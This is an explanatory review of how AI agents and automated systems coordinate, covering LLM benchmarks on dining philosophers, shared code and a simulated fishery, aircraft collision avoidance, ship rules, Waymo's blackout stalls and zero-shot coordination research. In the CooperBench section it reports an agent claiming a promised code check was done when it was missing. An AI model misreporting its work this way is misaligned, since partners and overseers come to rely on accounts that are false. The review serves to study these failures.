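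*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests LLM agents on the dining philosophers problem. At each of up to 30 steps, all five agents simultaneously choose whether to take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what they hold or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats and then puts them back. Hasan and BusiReddyGari varied the set-up mainly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often.

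| Gemini 2.5 Flash, five agents | Runs | Deadlocked (%) | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 30 | 90.0 | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7 | 0.141 |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0.0 | 0.557 |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0 | 0.532 |
| No messages, ordering rule | 20 | 0.0 | 0.733 |
| No messages, advice to wait now and then | 20 | 0.0 | 0.275 |

One round of messages made no detectable difference. All five agents write at once, so if each announces that it will take its left fork, they learn that they are about to clash but not who will give way. A second round lets one agent offer to wait, and a third lets the others adjust. After three rounds, agents made the move they had announced only 76% of the time, but they never deadlocked. Some agents can break their word without causing a deadlock in this puzzle, because a deadlock requires all five to hold one fork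 each while waiting for another, and a single agent that holds back prevents this.

The ordering rule took up one paragraph in each agent's instructions. Agents are numbered from 0 to 4. Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered agents take the left fork first, and an agent whose first fork is gone waits empty-handed. Agents 0 and 1 both start with the fork between them. If every agent obeys, whichever of them misses it holds nothing, so the five can never deadlock by holding one fork each. With only 20 runs, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%, both for the rule and for three rounds of talk.

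The rule also added no calls to the model, while three rounds of talk multiplied the number of calls by four to five. Agents following the rule ate 22 meals in 30 steps, compared with about 17 for agents that talked. But the agents that talked shared the meals more evenly, scoring 0.692 for fairness against 0.409, where 1 means equal shares.

Such scores can mislead, because a run with no meals gets a perfect 1 for fairness. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) describes a similar flaw in another version of the puzzle, where a run with no meals can earn a reward of 1.0 if the agents avoid both deadlock and idling. The puzzle is also unusually hard with five agents. With ten agents, no messages and no rule, Gemini deadlocked in only 10% of runs.

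### Copies that think alike

As a baseline, Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran a program that picks legal moves at random. It deadlocked in 13.3% of 30 runs, less often than any of the five language models. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of 20 runs, a difference from the baseline that could be due to chance, and the other four models ranged from 55% to 90%. Copies of one model tend to do the same thing when they face the same situation, while random moves differ from seat to seat.

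Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, worked out how much this sameness costs. Suppose two copies have to take different targets out of eight, and each picks target k with probability pₖ. They collide with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈², which is lowest when all eight targets are equally likely, and is then 1/8. No choice of model, shared prompt or randomness setting can get below that. The fewest steps in which two agents can clear eight targets is four, and the chance that they manage it is at most

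7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

To do better, the copies need something that tells them apart, such as a message or a label, but a label alone is not enough. When Yuan and colleagues called one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower", the two kept colliding because the names didn't specify which targets each should take. Asking each agent to predict what its partner would do worked better, but when the agents had to split up, the predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

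Yuan and colleagues then gave every agent the same reasoning steps. Each agent worked out whether the labels already divided the work and whether each target needed one agent or several, decided how the whole team should divide the work, and took the part that matched its own label. Across tasks that required splitting up, meeting or both, agents following these steps succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted their partners. The agents following the steps exchanged no messages, but they shared a model and instructions, which agents from different developers may not share.

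### Where to edit and what to build

Two agents can each write code that works on its own but fails when combined. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests for this problem with 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. They work in separate copies of the code and cannot see each other's copy, but any message one agent sends appears in the other's next prompt. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed 25% of the tasks, about half as many as a single agent that wrote both features.

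Messages between agents significantly reduced merge conflicts, which arise when two agents make incompatible changes to the same lines, for four of the five models tested. They did not significantly raise any model's success rate, though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging.

Khatua and colleagues explain the difference by separating where agents work from what they build. Agents were fairly good at agreeing on where to work. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Runs without conflicts also contained more references to specific line numbers, averaging 32.6 against 22.5. Nobody assigned agents to plan early, so other differences between the runs may account for part of the gap in conflict rates, though it held at seven of eight levels of difficulty. But a clean merge only means that the agents'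 edits did not overlap. In one failed run, the agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of code that merges cleanly but still fails. One agent speeds up a shop's software by keeping a copy of each price it looks up. Another adds a way to change many prices at once in the main database. Each change works alone, but when they are combined, a price that falls from 100 to 80 still shows as 100, because the second agent had no information about the copy and did not update it.

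To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write code that relied on an existing function while a script changed that function's name, inputs or output. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short message describing the finished change before writing its code, the combined code worked in 89 of 108 runs. A message about what a partner has built can therefore be very effective, at least when it is complete, correct and early. An agent that is still working often cannot send such a message, because it has not finished deciding what to build.

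The tasks were designed to produce these failures. Xia and colleagues also took 417 pairs of changes that human developers had made to Django, a widely used web framework, and had agents write each pair separately. Only one of 834 runs failed in this way. Human review may already have made those pairs compatible, so neither figure shows how often parallel agents break each other's code in everyday work.

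### Promises a partner can check

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted them by hand according to cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist, which they call a failure of expectation. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or made a promise its partner could not check. Only 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as an unanswered question. A better communication channel would probably not have fixed most of these runs, because the agents had exchanged the information and then failed to use it or keep their promises.

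One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done. After the merge, the check was missing. Its partner had built on the claim and could not verify it without seeing the other copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues recommend *checkable commitments*, promises specific enough for a partner to verify. An agent might paste in the exact name and inputs of the function it has written, or give the line where it will insert the function. They also suspect that training contributes to the problem by teaching models to distrust claims they cannot verify, which is sensible with a stranger but unhelpful with a partner whose work they cannot see.

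Software could also enforce agents' commitments. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes enforceable declarations of what each agent intends to change, though its main test, on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, was still being planned. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. A planner gives each agent a separate part of the code and sets the order in which their changes are merged. According to the paper, the schedule helps only if it describes those parts accurately and the agents stay within them.

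### Newer models, late readers

The CooperBench models date from 2025. In late 2026, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test with Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models (*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, 2026). Their agents work for different people, who may not know about one another. In some tasks, the two requests require conflicting changes to the same code. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants the option of descending order, and both requests mean rewriting the same line. In other tasks, each agent writes one side of a connection, and the two sides have to fit. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the final code met both requests. The open-weight figures are averages over six combinations of model and coding tool.

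| How the agents worked | Competing requests: Opus 4.8 | Competing requests: open-weight | Connected parts: Opus 4.8 | Connected parts: open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 60 | 86 | 72 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 19 | 57 | 53 |
| In parallel, aware but silent | 26 | 19 | 60 | 58 |
| In parallel, free messages | 20 | 24 | 63 | 66 |
| In parallel, messages at set checkpoints | 22 | 27 | 71 | 64 |
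| In parallel, messages and the partner's full request | 56 | 48 | 83 | 71 |
| One after the other, no messages | 54 | 60 | 77 | 71 |

A message channel alone recovered little of the performance the agents lost by working in parallel. The open-weight models made small but consistent gains. Opus 4.8 attempted only 50 tasks with competing requests and 35 with connected parts, so most of the differences between its results with and without messages could be due to chance. Its best result with messages, using a separate inbox for each agent, was 32% on competing requests, far below the 62% that one agent achieved alone.

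In 88% of conversations about competing requests, the Opus agents discussed the code in dispute, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But they had to fetch their messages, and they mainly did so at the start and end of a turn. About a third of messages went unread, and agents read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. By then, each agent had often committed to a design.

Giving each agent its partner's full request changed what the agents agreed on in conversation. With this information, they named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of conversations about competing requests. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one. Sometimes one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew, which works for two agents but would defeat the purpose of having a hundred.

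Taking turns worked about as well as telling the agents everything, and it required no messages. The second agent could read the first one's finished code, which is more complete than any description and leaves no room for misreporting. But when agents could also see the history of who had changed what, they overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers instead of 15%, apparently because they mistook unfamiliar edits for failed attempts at their own task. Turn-taking also makes agents wait, so Mediratta and colleagues consider it impractical for large teams. They chose tasks that require coordination, so their success rates don't show how often such clashes arise in practice either.

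### Five fishers and a lake

Agents sharing a fishery can gain by getting in each other's way, unlike agents in the fork puzzle and the coding tasks. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and talk. The fish left in the lake then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the agents take 50 tons in total from a full lake, it refills completely, so each can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If less than 5 tons remains, the fishery collapses permanently. A full run lasts 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and waste in a river.

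Piatti and colleagues stopped agents from communicating in tests of the four models that had preserved the resource in more than 10% of runs, of which GPT-4o did best. Without communication, agents overused the resource by 22% more. When agents could talk, most conversations produced an agreed limit at or below the sustainable catch. Agreement is easier here than in a software project because the agents only have to settle on one number. It is also easy to check whether they kept to the limit, since all the catches become public a month later.

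However, the agents talk only after the first catch, which is too late for some groups. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery test and got matching results for the models they reran. They also tried GPT-4o-mini, whose agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake before anyone had spoken. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, kept the same model fishing for all 12 months. Like the ordering rule for forks, an instruction that every agent has from the start can take effect before they exchange any messages.

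Newer models still need help to cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), summarising other experiments, notes that capable models can fail to cooperate even when coordinating costs nothing. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim without letting agents talk, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model. Ordinary agents lasted 26.5% of the 12 rounds on average. Agents asked to predict what the others would do lasted only 32.2%, since expecting others to overfish is a reason to fish first. Agents that followed the shared reasoning steps lasted 85.2%. No version of the experiment let agents talk, so it cannot show whether talking would have worked as well.

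Agents can also turn what they say into binding rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let eight models discuss the fishery and, in half the runs, write laws as short programs. If a majority voted for a law, the simulation enforced it every round. Each agent also needed 7 tons a month to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, all agents survived the full 12 rounds in 21 of 40 runs where they could only talk, and in 30 of 40 where they could also pass laws. That difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made.

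Under scarcity, laws made no clear difference. When the lake could just barely feed all five agents, 5% of groups avoided starvation, whether or not they had laws. When it could not feed all five, no group avoided starvation by talk alone, and one in 40 did with laws. Agents often drafted laws that would have removed a member to save the rest, then voted them down. Enforcement keeps agents from breaking their promises, but they still have to agree on a useful law.

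### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also tested what happens when an outsider joins. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into sustainable habits. A fifth then joined with no knowledge of the earlier months and with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average agent's total catch fell by almost half. Incomes also became much less equal.

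In the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back because the others discussed the sustainable limit with it. But there were only 15 runs of each kind, and the drop in survival was a difference of three runs, from eight to five. The newcomer was also both selfish and a stranger, and the test cannot separate the two effects. Its selfishness might have caused most of the damage, whether or not it was a stranger.

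Curvo and colleagues instead mixed models in one group from the beginning, which is closer to the case of an agent that is careless rather than greedy. They put one GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four agents running the stronger DeepSeek-V3. It overfished in the first month but agreed to cut back when the others raised the matter, and the fish stock lasted the full year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three lasted the year. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents also agreed to cut back after discussion, but the first month's catch had already been too large, and those groups lasted less than four months on average.

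## Aircraft, ships and robotaxis when messages fail or contradict rules

Airliners, ships and robotaxis already use both messages and rules, and accidents and delays have followed when the two conflicted or the messages stopped. In 2002, two aircraft collided after one crew received opposite instructions from two sources. Ships have collided after their officers agreed by radio to pass in a way the rules did not allow. In 2025, robotaxis programmed with the rule for a broken traffic light blocked streets while they waited for someone to confirm what to do.

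### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision-avoidance unit called TCAS II, which works independently of air traffic control. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how it works in its 2011 booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*:

1. The unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. From the replies it works out each aircraft's distance, direction and, if the transponder reports it, altitude.
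2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how much time is left. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.
3. If another aircraft becomes a possible threat, the unit issues a *traffic advisory*, which prompts the pilots to look for it. If the threat becomes more serious, the unit issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend".
4. If both aircraft have TCAS II, each unit sends the other its choice as a restriction. A unit that has chosen to climb limits the other to descending, and repeats this message every second until the advisory ends.

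Each unit checks for a message from the other before it chooses a direction. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses first, and the other then takes the opposite direction. If both choose at once and pick the same direction, an agreed rule requires the unit with the higher address, an identification number, to reverse its choice.

At 1,500 feet per minute, a typical rate for these manoeuvres, an aircraft climbs or descends 25 feet per second. If one climbs and the other descends, the vertical gap between them grows by 50 feet per second, whereas if both descend at that rate, the gap stays the same.

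A TCAS unit that receives no message chooses a direction from the two aircraft's positions and movements, as it would if the other aircraft had no TCAS. Its crew still gets an advisory, but the other pilot might move the same way. If the other aircraft's transponder doesn't report altitude, the unit can issue only traffic advisories, and if the other aircraft has no working transponder, the unit gives no protection. Some systems from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked only when both aircraft carried the same equipment. TCAS gives at least some protection against most aircraft without it because it uses the transponders they already have.

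The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. This protection depends on pilots responding in the way the system was designed for.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet approached each other at right angles, at the same altitude, near Überlingen in southern Germany. *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* attributes the conflict to a lapse by air traffic control. The two TCAS units issued opposite advisories, as intended, telling the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Boeing's crew descended as advised. The Tupolev's crew also descended, because the controller told them to.

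BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, reproduces a cockpit transcript in which one member of the Tupolev's crew says "It says 'climb'" and another says "He is guiding us down". Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's unit issued an advisory to climb faster. The collision killed all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing, according to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

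The Tupolev's crew received both instructions and had to decide which to follow. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators found that international rules on responding to advisories were ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers interpreted them differently. Two crews could therefore have learned different priorities. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide for its controller training and safety management.

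According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account, US pilots had already learned to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, and international rules now match that practice. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that ignores a resolution advisory takes on responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

The FAA sets an order of priority among alerts and controllers' instructions. Pilots may depart from a controller's instructions to follow a resolution advisory, but not because of a traffic advisory alone. Warnings about the ground or dangerous winds silence TCAS's spoken alerts. Once a crew reports that it is following a resolution advisory, controllers must not contradict it. This rule depends on the crew's report getting through, because a controller who has not heard it may still give a conflicting instruction.

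### Adapting to a crew that disobeys

Crews may not follow a priority even when it is clear. TCAS version 7.0, whose standard dates from 1997, could already reverse a pair of advisories during an encounter. The unit with the lower address reverses its own advisory and sends the new direction to the other unit, which then reverses too.

However, this reversal logic had a weakness in vertical chases, where two aircraft at similar altitudes both climb or both descend because one crew follows its advisory and the other does not. Pilots manoeuvred against their advisories in both the Überlingen collision and a 2001 near miss in Japan. Version 7.1 added logic that recognises a vertical chase and can reverse the advisories. If both aircraft are descending, for example, the crew that obeyed is now advised to climb, and the other crew is advised to descend, as it is already doing. The new logic therefore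 relies on how the aircraft are actually moving, even when this contradicts the earlier messages.

In an encounter between two TCAS aircraft, the units can make only one reversal of this kind. If the crew that disobeyed starts to climb just as the reversal takes effect, both aircraft could again move in the same direction.

Changing a shared standard took years. Engineers proposed the new logic in 2004, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018). The FAA dates the finished standard to June 2008 and expected the first units to enter service in 2010 or 2011.

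Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old wording always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots misunderstood it and did the opposite.

### Why ships should not negotiate by radio

Ships avoid one another mainly by following agreed rules, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs. When two ships under engine power can see each other, three rules cover most encounters:

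- If they meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side.
- If their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, if possible, avoids passing in front of it.
- If one overtakes the other, the overtaking ship gives way.

The *give-way* ship must act early and make a large enough change for the other to notice. The *stand-on* ship must keep its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict where it will be. If both changed course, they might turn towards each other. The stand-on ship may manoeuvre once it becomes clear that the give-way ship is failing to act, and must do so once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The British guidance *MGN 369 (M+F) Amendment 1* explains that a separate rule applies in fog, under which neither ship is the stand-on ship.

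Officers can also talk by VHF radio, but the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency advises against using it to negotiate how to pass. Its guidance note, *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), warns that officers may talk to the wrong ship, misunderstand each other, lose time they need to manoeuvre, or agree on something that breaks the rules.

In a case published in 2002, two ships were approaching each other in fog when an officer with limited English asked for a "red to red" (port side to port side) passing but meant the opposite. The other crew acknowledged the call, neither crew monitored the manoeuvre properly, and the ships collided. In 2014, a bulk carrier and a container ship collided in open sea with little traffic around after their officers agreed by radio on a manoeuvre that broke the rules. The officers had not spoken English, the working language of both ships, so an officer taking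 over the watch could not understand the agreement.

In a case published in 2006, an officer on one of two approaching ships agreed to pass starboard to starboard with someone who turned out to be on a third ship. The plan required one of the approaching ships to turn against the rules, and the two collided. The agency concludes that if the officer had agreed to a manoeuvre that followed the rules, the ships would have passed safely despite the mistaken identity.

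An agreement that repeats the rule does no harm if it reaches the wrong ship, because the intended ship should follow the rule anyway. An agreement that contradicts the rule is safe only if both ships act on it. Suppose each ship independently has a 95% chance of acting on such an agreement and otherwise follows the rule. The chance that exactly one ship acts on it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%.

Many ships now broadcast their identity and position automatically through a system called AIS, which makes it easier to call the right one. The agency still advises against negotiating. Some vessels don't carry AIS, and masters can switch it off. Even knowing which ship is answering does not prevent misunderstandings about the manoeuvre.

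These cases all come from collisions. Ships that agreed by radio and passed safely would not appear in accident reports, so the cases cannot show whether radio negotiation prevents more collisions than it causes. The agency accepts that officers may sometimes use radio negotiation, for example in waters where ships take on pilots, but tells them to follow the rules as closely as possible. Even an accurate message can distract officers. In a 1995 case, the judge thought talking by radio had probably contributed to a collision, if only because it took the officers' attention away from their radar.

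### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation blacked out almost a third of San Francisco, where the robotaxi company Waymo operates. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars can also ask remote staff for advice when the software is uncertain. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that the staff can suggest the safest action but do not steer the car.

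The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But they sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to congestion. The company suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a more serious account in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is hard to reconcile with Axios's figure of about 1,000 Waymo cars in the city.

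A backlog of help requests can stop much of a fleet. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 1,000 cars, each moving car asks for help once every 25 minutes on average, and staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At first, the cars send 40 requests a minute, so a queue builds up. Cars stop while they wait and don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing once half the fleet is waiting and the other 500 cars send 20 requests a minute. Each car then waits about 25 minutes for an answer. If moving cars asked only a quarter as often, they would send at most 10 requests a minute, and the staff could keep up.

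Waymo's main fix was to reduce the need for confirmation checks. It had introduced them as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews. The cars still need a working channel to learn about an outage, unless they can recognise a widespread blackout themselves.

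Outside experts initially suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised other possibilities, including that the cars had rejected the advice they received or that the company had managed the queue badly. Smith also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them could matter. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the problem appeared to be Waymo's fleet management, which could not handle so many requests at once, rather than the cars' software. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

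A TCAS unit that receives no message still chooses a direction. Waymo's cars also had a rule that did not depend on messages, but some waited for confirmation anyway, and the company's account gives no time limit after which they would proceed without it. Stopping may be safe for one car at the side of the road, but not for hundreds of cars in traffic lanes that ambulances need. Smith says that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably does not meet the industry's definition of level 4 automation, which requires a car to reach a safe state without human help.

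State regulators approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026 despite the blackout, after asking the company how it would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout and warning that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the scope of the review, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for whether the cars drive safely. That department has said it is developing rules for remote operators, according to CBT News. At the city hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it had for each car. Koopman wants regulators to go further and require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises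 Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets again in 2026, for different reasons. Some ran out of charge over the Fourth of July holiday, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). In November, others could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused the service, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

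### Which instruction comes first

The right order of priority differs between systems. In the air, a resolution advisory, which two units may have coordinated by message, outranks a controller's instruction. At sea, the collision rules outrank a radio agreement, and on the road, a police officer's signal outranks a traffic light. These cases therefore favour neither messages nor rules. Überlingen and the ship collisions do support the narrower conclusion that agents using both need to agree beforehand on which comes first. The blackout is weaker evidence for this, because the main problem was too many requests for confirmation, not an instruction that contradicted the rule.

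Agents also need to know when an overriding instruction ends. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet of 4,488 cars to improve how they respond to people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer, but something then briefly obstructed the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If a lorry hides an officer from view, a car must determine whether the last signal still applies. TCAS makes this clearer by repeating its coordination message every second and announcing "Clear of conflict" when the advisory ends.

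In other cases, the cars failed to treat a warning as an overriding instruction. One Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing all lanes of a freeway. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that human drivers would have understood what the police wanted even without a specific rule. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. A second recall covers 11 incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. Waymo has stopped using freeways across the US while it works on a fix.

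Two of Waymo's rules may have conflicted when its robotaxis encountered school buses. The cars would stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then sometimes drive off before the lights went out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also mentions features that keep the cars from delaying priority vehicles such as school buses. If those features made the cars move, a rule about clearing the way overrode a signal to stay stopped. Waymo updated the software in late 2025, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed.

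## Zero-shot coordination between agents built apart

The collision-avoidance units in two airliners work together the first time they meet because every manufacturer builds them to one published standard. Most AI agents have no such standard. Two well-meaning agents from different developers may have different habits or give different meanings to the same signal, and they may have no time to resolve these differences. *Zero-shot coordination* means building agents that work with unfamiliar partners the first time they meet, when all the designers share this goal. The designers can agree on a general method for building agents, but they can't train the agents together or agree on particular conventions, such as which side of the road to use.

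### The lever that pays less

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they both choose the same lever.

Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point when both pull it, never the one worth 0.9. But each training run settles on a lever by chance, so agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both pulled the 0.9 lever, they would earn 0.9 every time. It is the only lever that two designers can single out from the rules alone, because the other nine are interchangeable.

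A training method called Other-Play applies this reasoning to more complicated games. A relabelling, written φ, swaps names within a game without changing its rules or payoffs, as when two levers that both pay 1 trade places. If J(π₁, π₂) is the average reward when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂, ordinary self-play looks for the pair with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair that maximises

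the average, over all relabellings φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Each agent trains on its own randomly relabelled copy of the game, so it can't rely on its partner to break ties the same way.

Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability x and otherwise pull one of the nine. Averaged over relabellings, they earn

0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9.

The expected payoff is 0.11 when x is 0, about 0.25 when x is one half, and 0.9 when x is 1, so Other-Play picks the 0.9 lever. It would still pick that lever if the lever's payoff were only 0.12.

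On a narrow road, left and right are interchangeable, so Other-Play can't choose a side. If the cars have a safe fallback that loses less than 5, such as slowing down to let the other pass, Other-Play will select it over guessing, which loses 5 on average in the earlier example.

The method depends on the other designers using it too. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent should choose differently when its partners were trained by ordinary self-play. Those partners never pull the 0.9 lever, so the agent does better to pull one of the nine and hope for a match. Relabelling can serve a different purpose in ad hoc teamwork, where designers build one agent to adapt to whatever teammates it meets. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, relabel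 the game to show their agent more conventions during training.

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points, and the game ends early after three mistakes. Agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with partners from their own training run but 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

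Shuffling the colours during training, as Other-Play requires, raised the score to 15.32 when agents from separate training runs played together. Without Other-Play, an extra training task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65. Using both raised it to 22.07.

### Ties that relabelling leaves

Other-Play can still produce incompatible agents. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each choose between two levers. In each round, the players earn 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

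In the first round, the two agents can only guess. If they match, they can match again in the second round, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they guess again. Either plan earns 0.5 on average, and no plan does better under relabelling, so agents from one training run may learn to repeat and agents from another to switch. If an agent that repeats meets one that switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and they lose 0.5 on average.

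The designers could avoid this by agreeing on a formula that ranks equally good plans. Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play with such a formula is the best possible method when designers share a learning algorithm but no labels. They still rejected it as a solution to zero-shot coordination, because an arbitrary formula agreed in advance is itself a convention. They suggested that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, settings or random seeds, though they admitted that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

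### Taking hints literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem by limiting what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green reveals its colour. If the players have agreed to give colour hints only for playable cards, the hint also means "play this". A partner who doesn't share that agreement can rely only on the colour.

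An agent trained by off-belief learning treats the past and the future differently. It interprets past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, usually one that acts at random, and it expects everyone to follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The value it assigns to a history h is therefore

the sum, over every situation s that fits h, of P(s | h, π₀) × V(s),

where P(s | h, π₀) is the chance of situation s if π₀ had produced that history, and V(s) is the reward the players can expect from s if they all follow π₁.

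A random player doesn't choose hints based on which cards are playable, so the agent uses only their literal content. It can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts in them. Hu and colleagues proved that each starting policy π₀ leads to exactly one trained policy π₁, provided that agents act with a little randomness, which spreads their choices evenly over equally good actions. In theory, separate training runs therefore produce the same agent. Designers can repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀, so that a level 2 agent interprets hints as if a level 1 agent had given them.

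In Hanabi, level 1 agents averaged 20.92 with partners from their own training run and 20.85 with partners from other runs. Level 4 agents scored 24.10 and 23.76, respectively.

The uniqueness proof for off-belief learning covers only games in which players take turns. If two cars must choose a side at the same moment, neither has a past action to interpret, so off-belief learning is no different from self-play. Designers can train the agents as if one player moved first, but the result may depend on which player that is, and the designers would have to agree on the order.

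### A cat, a dog and a light

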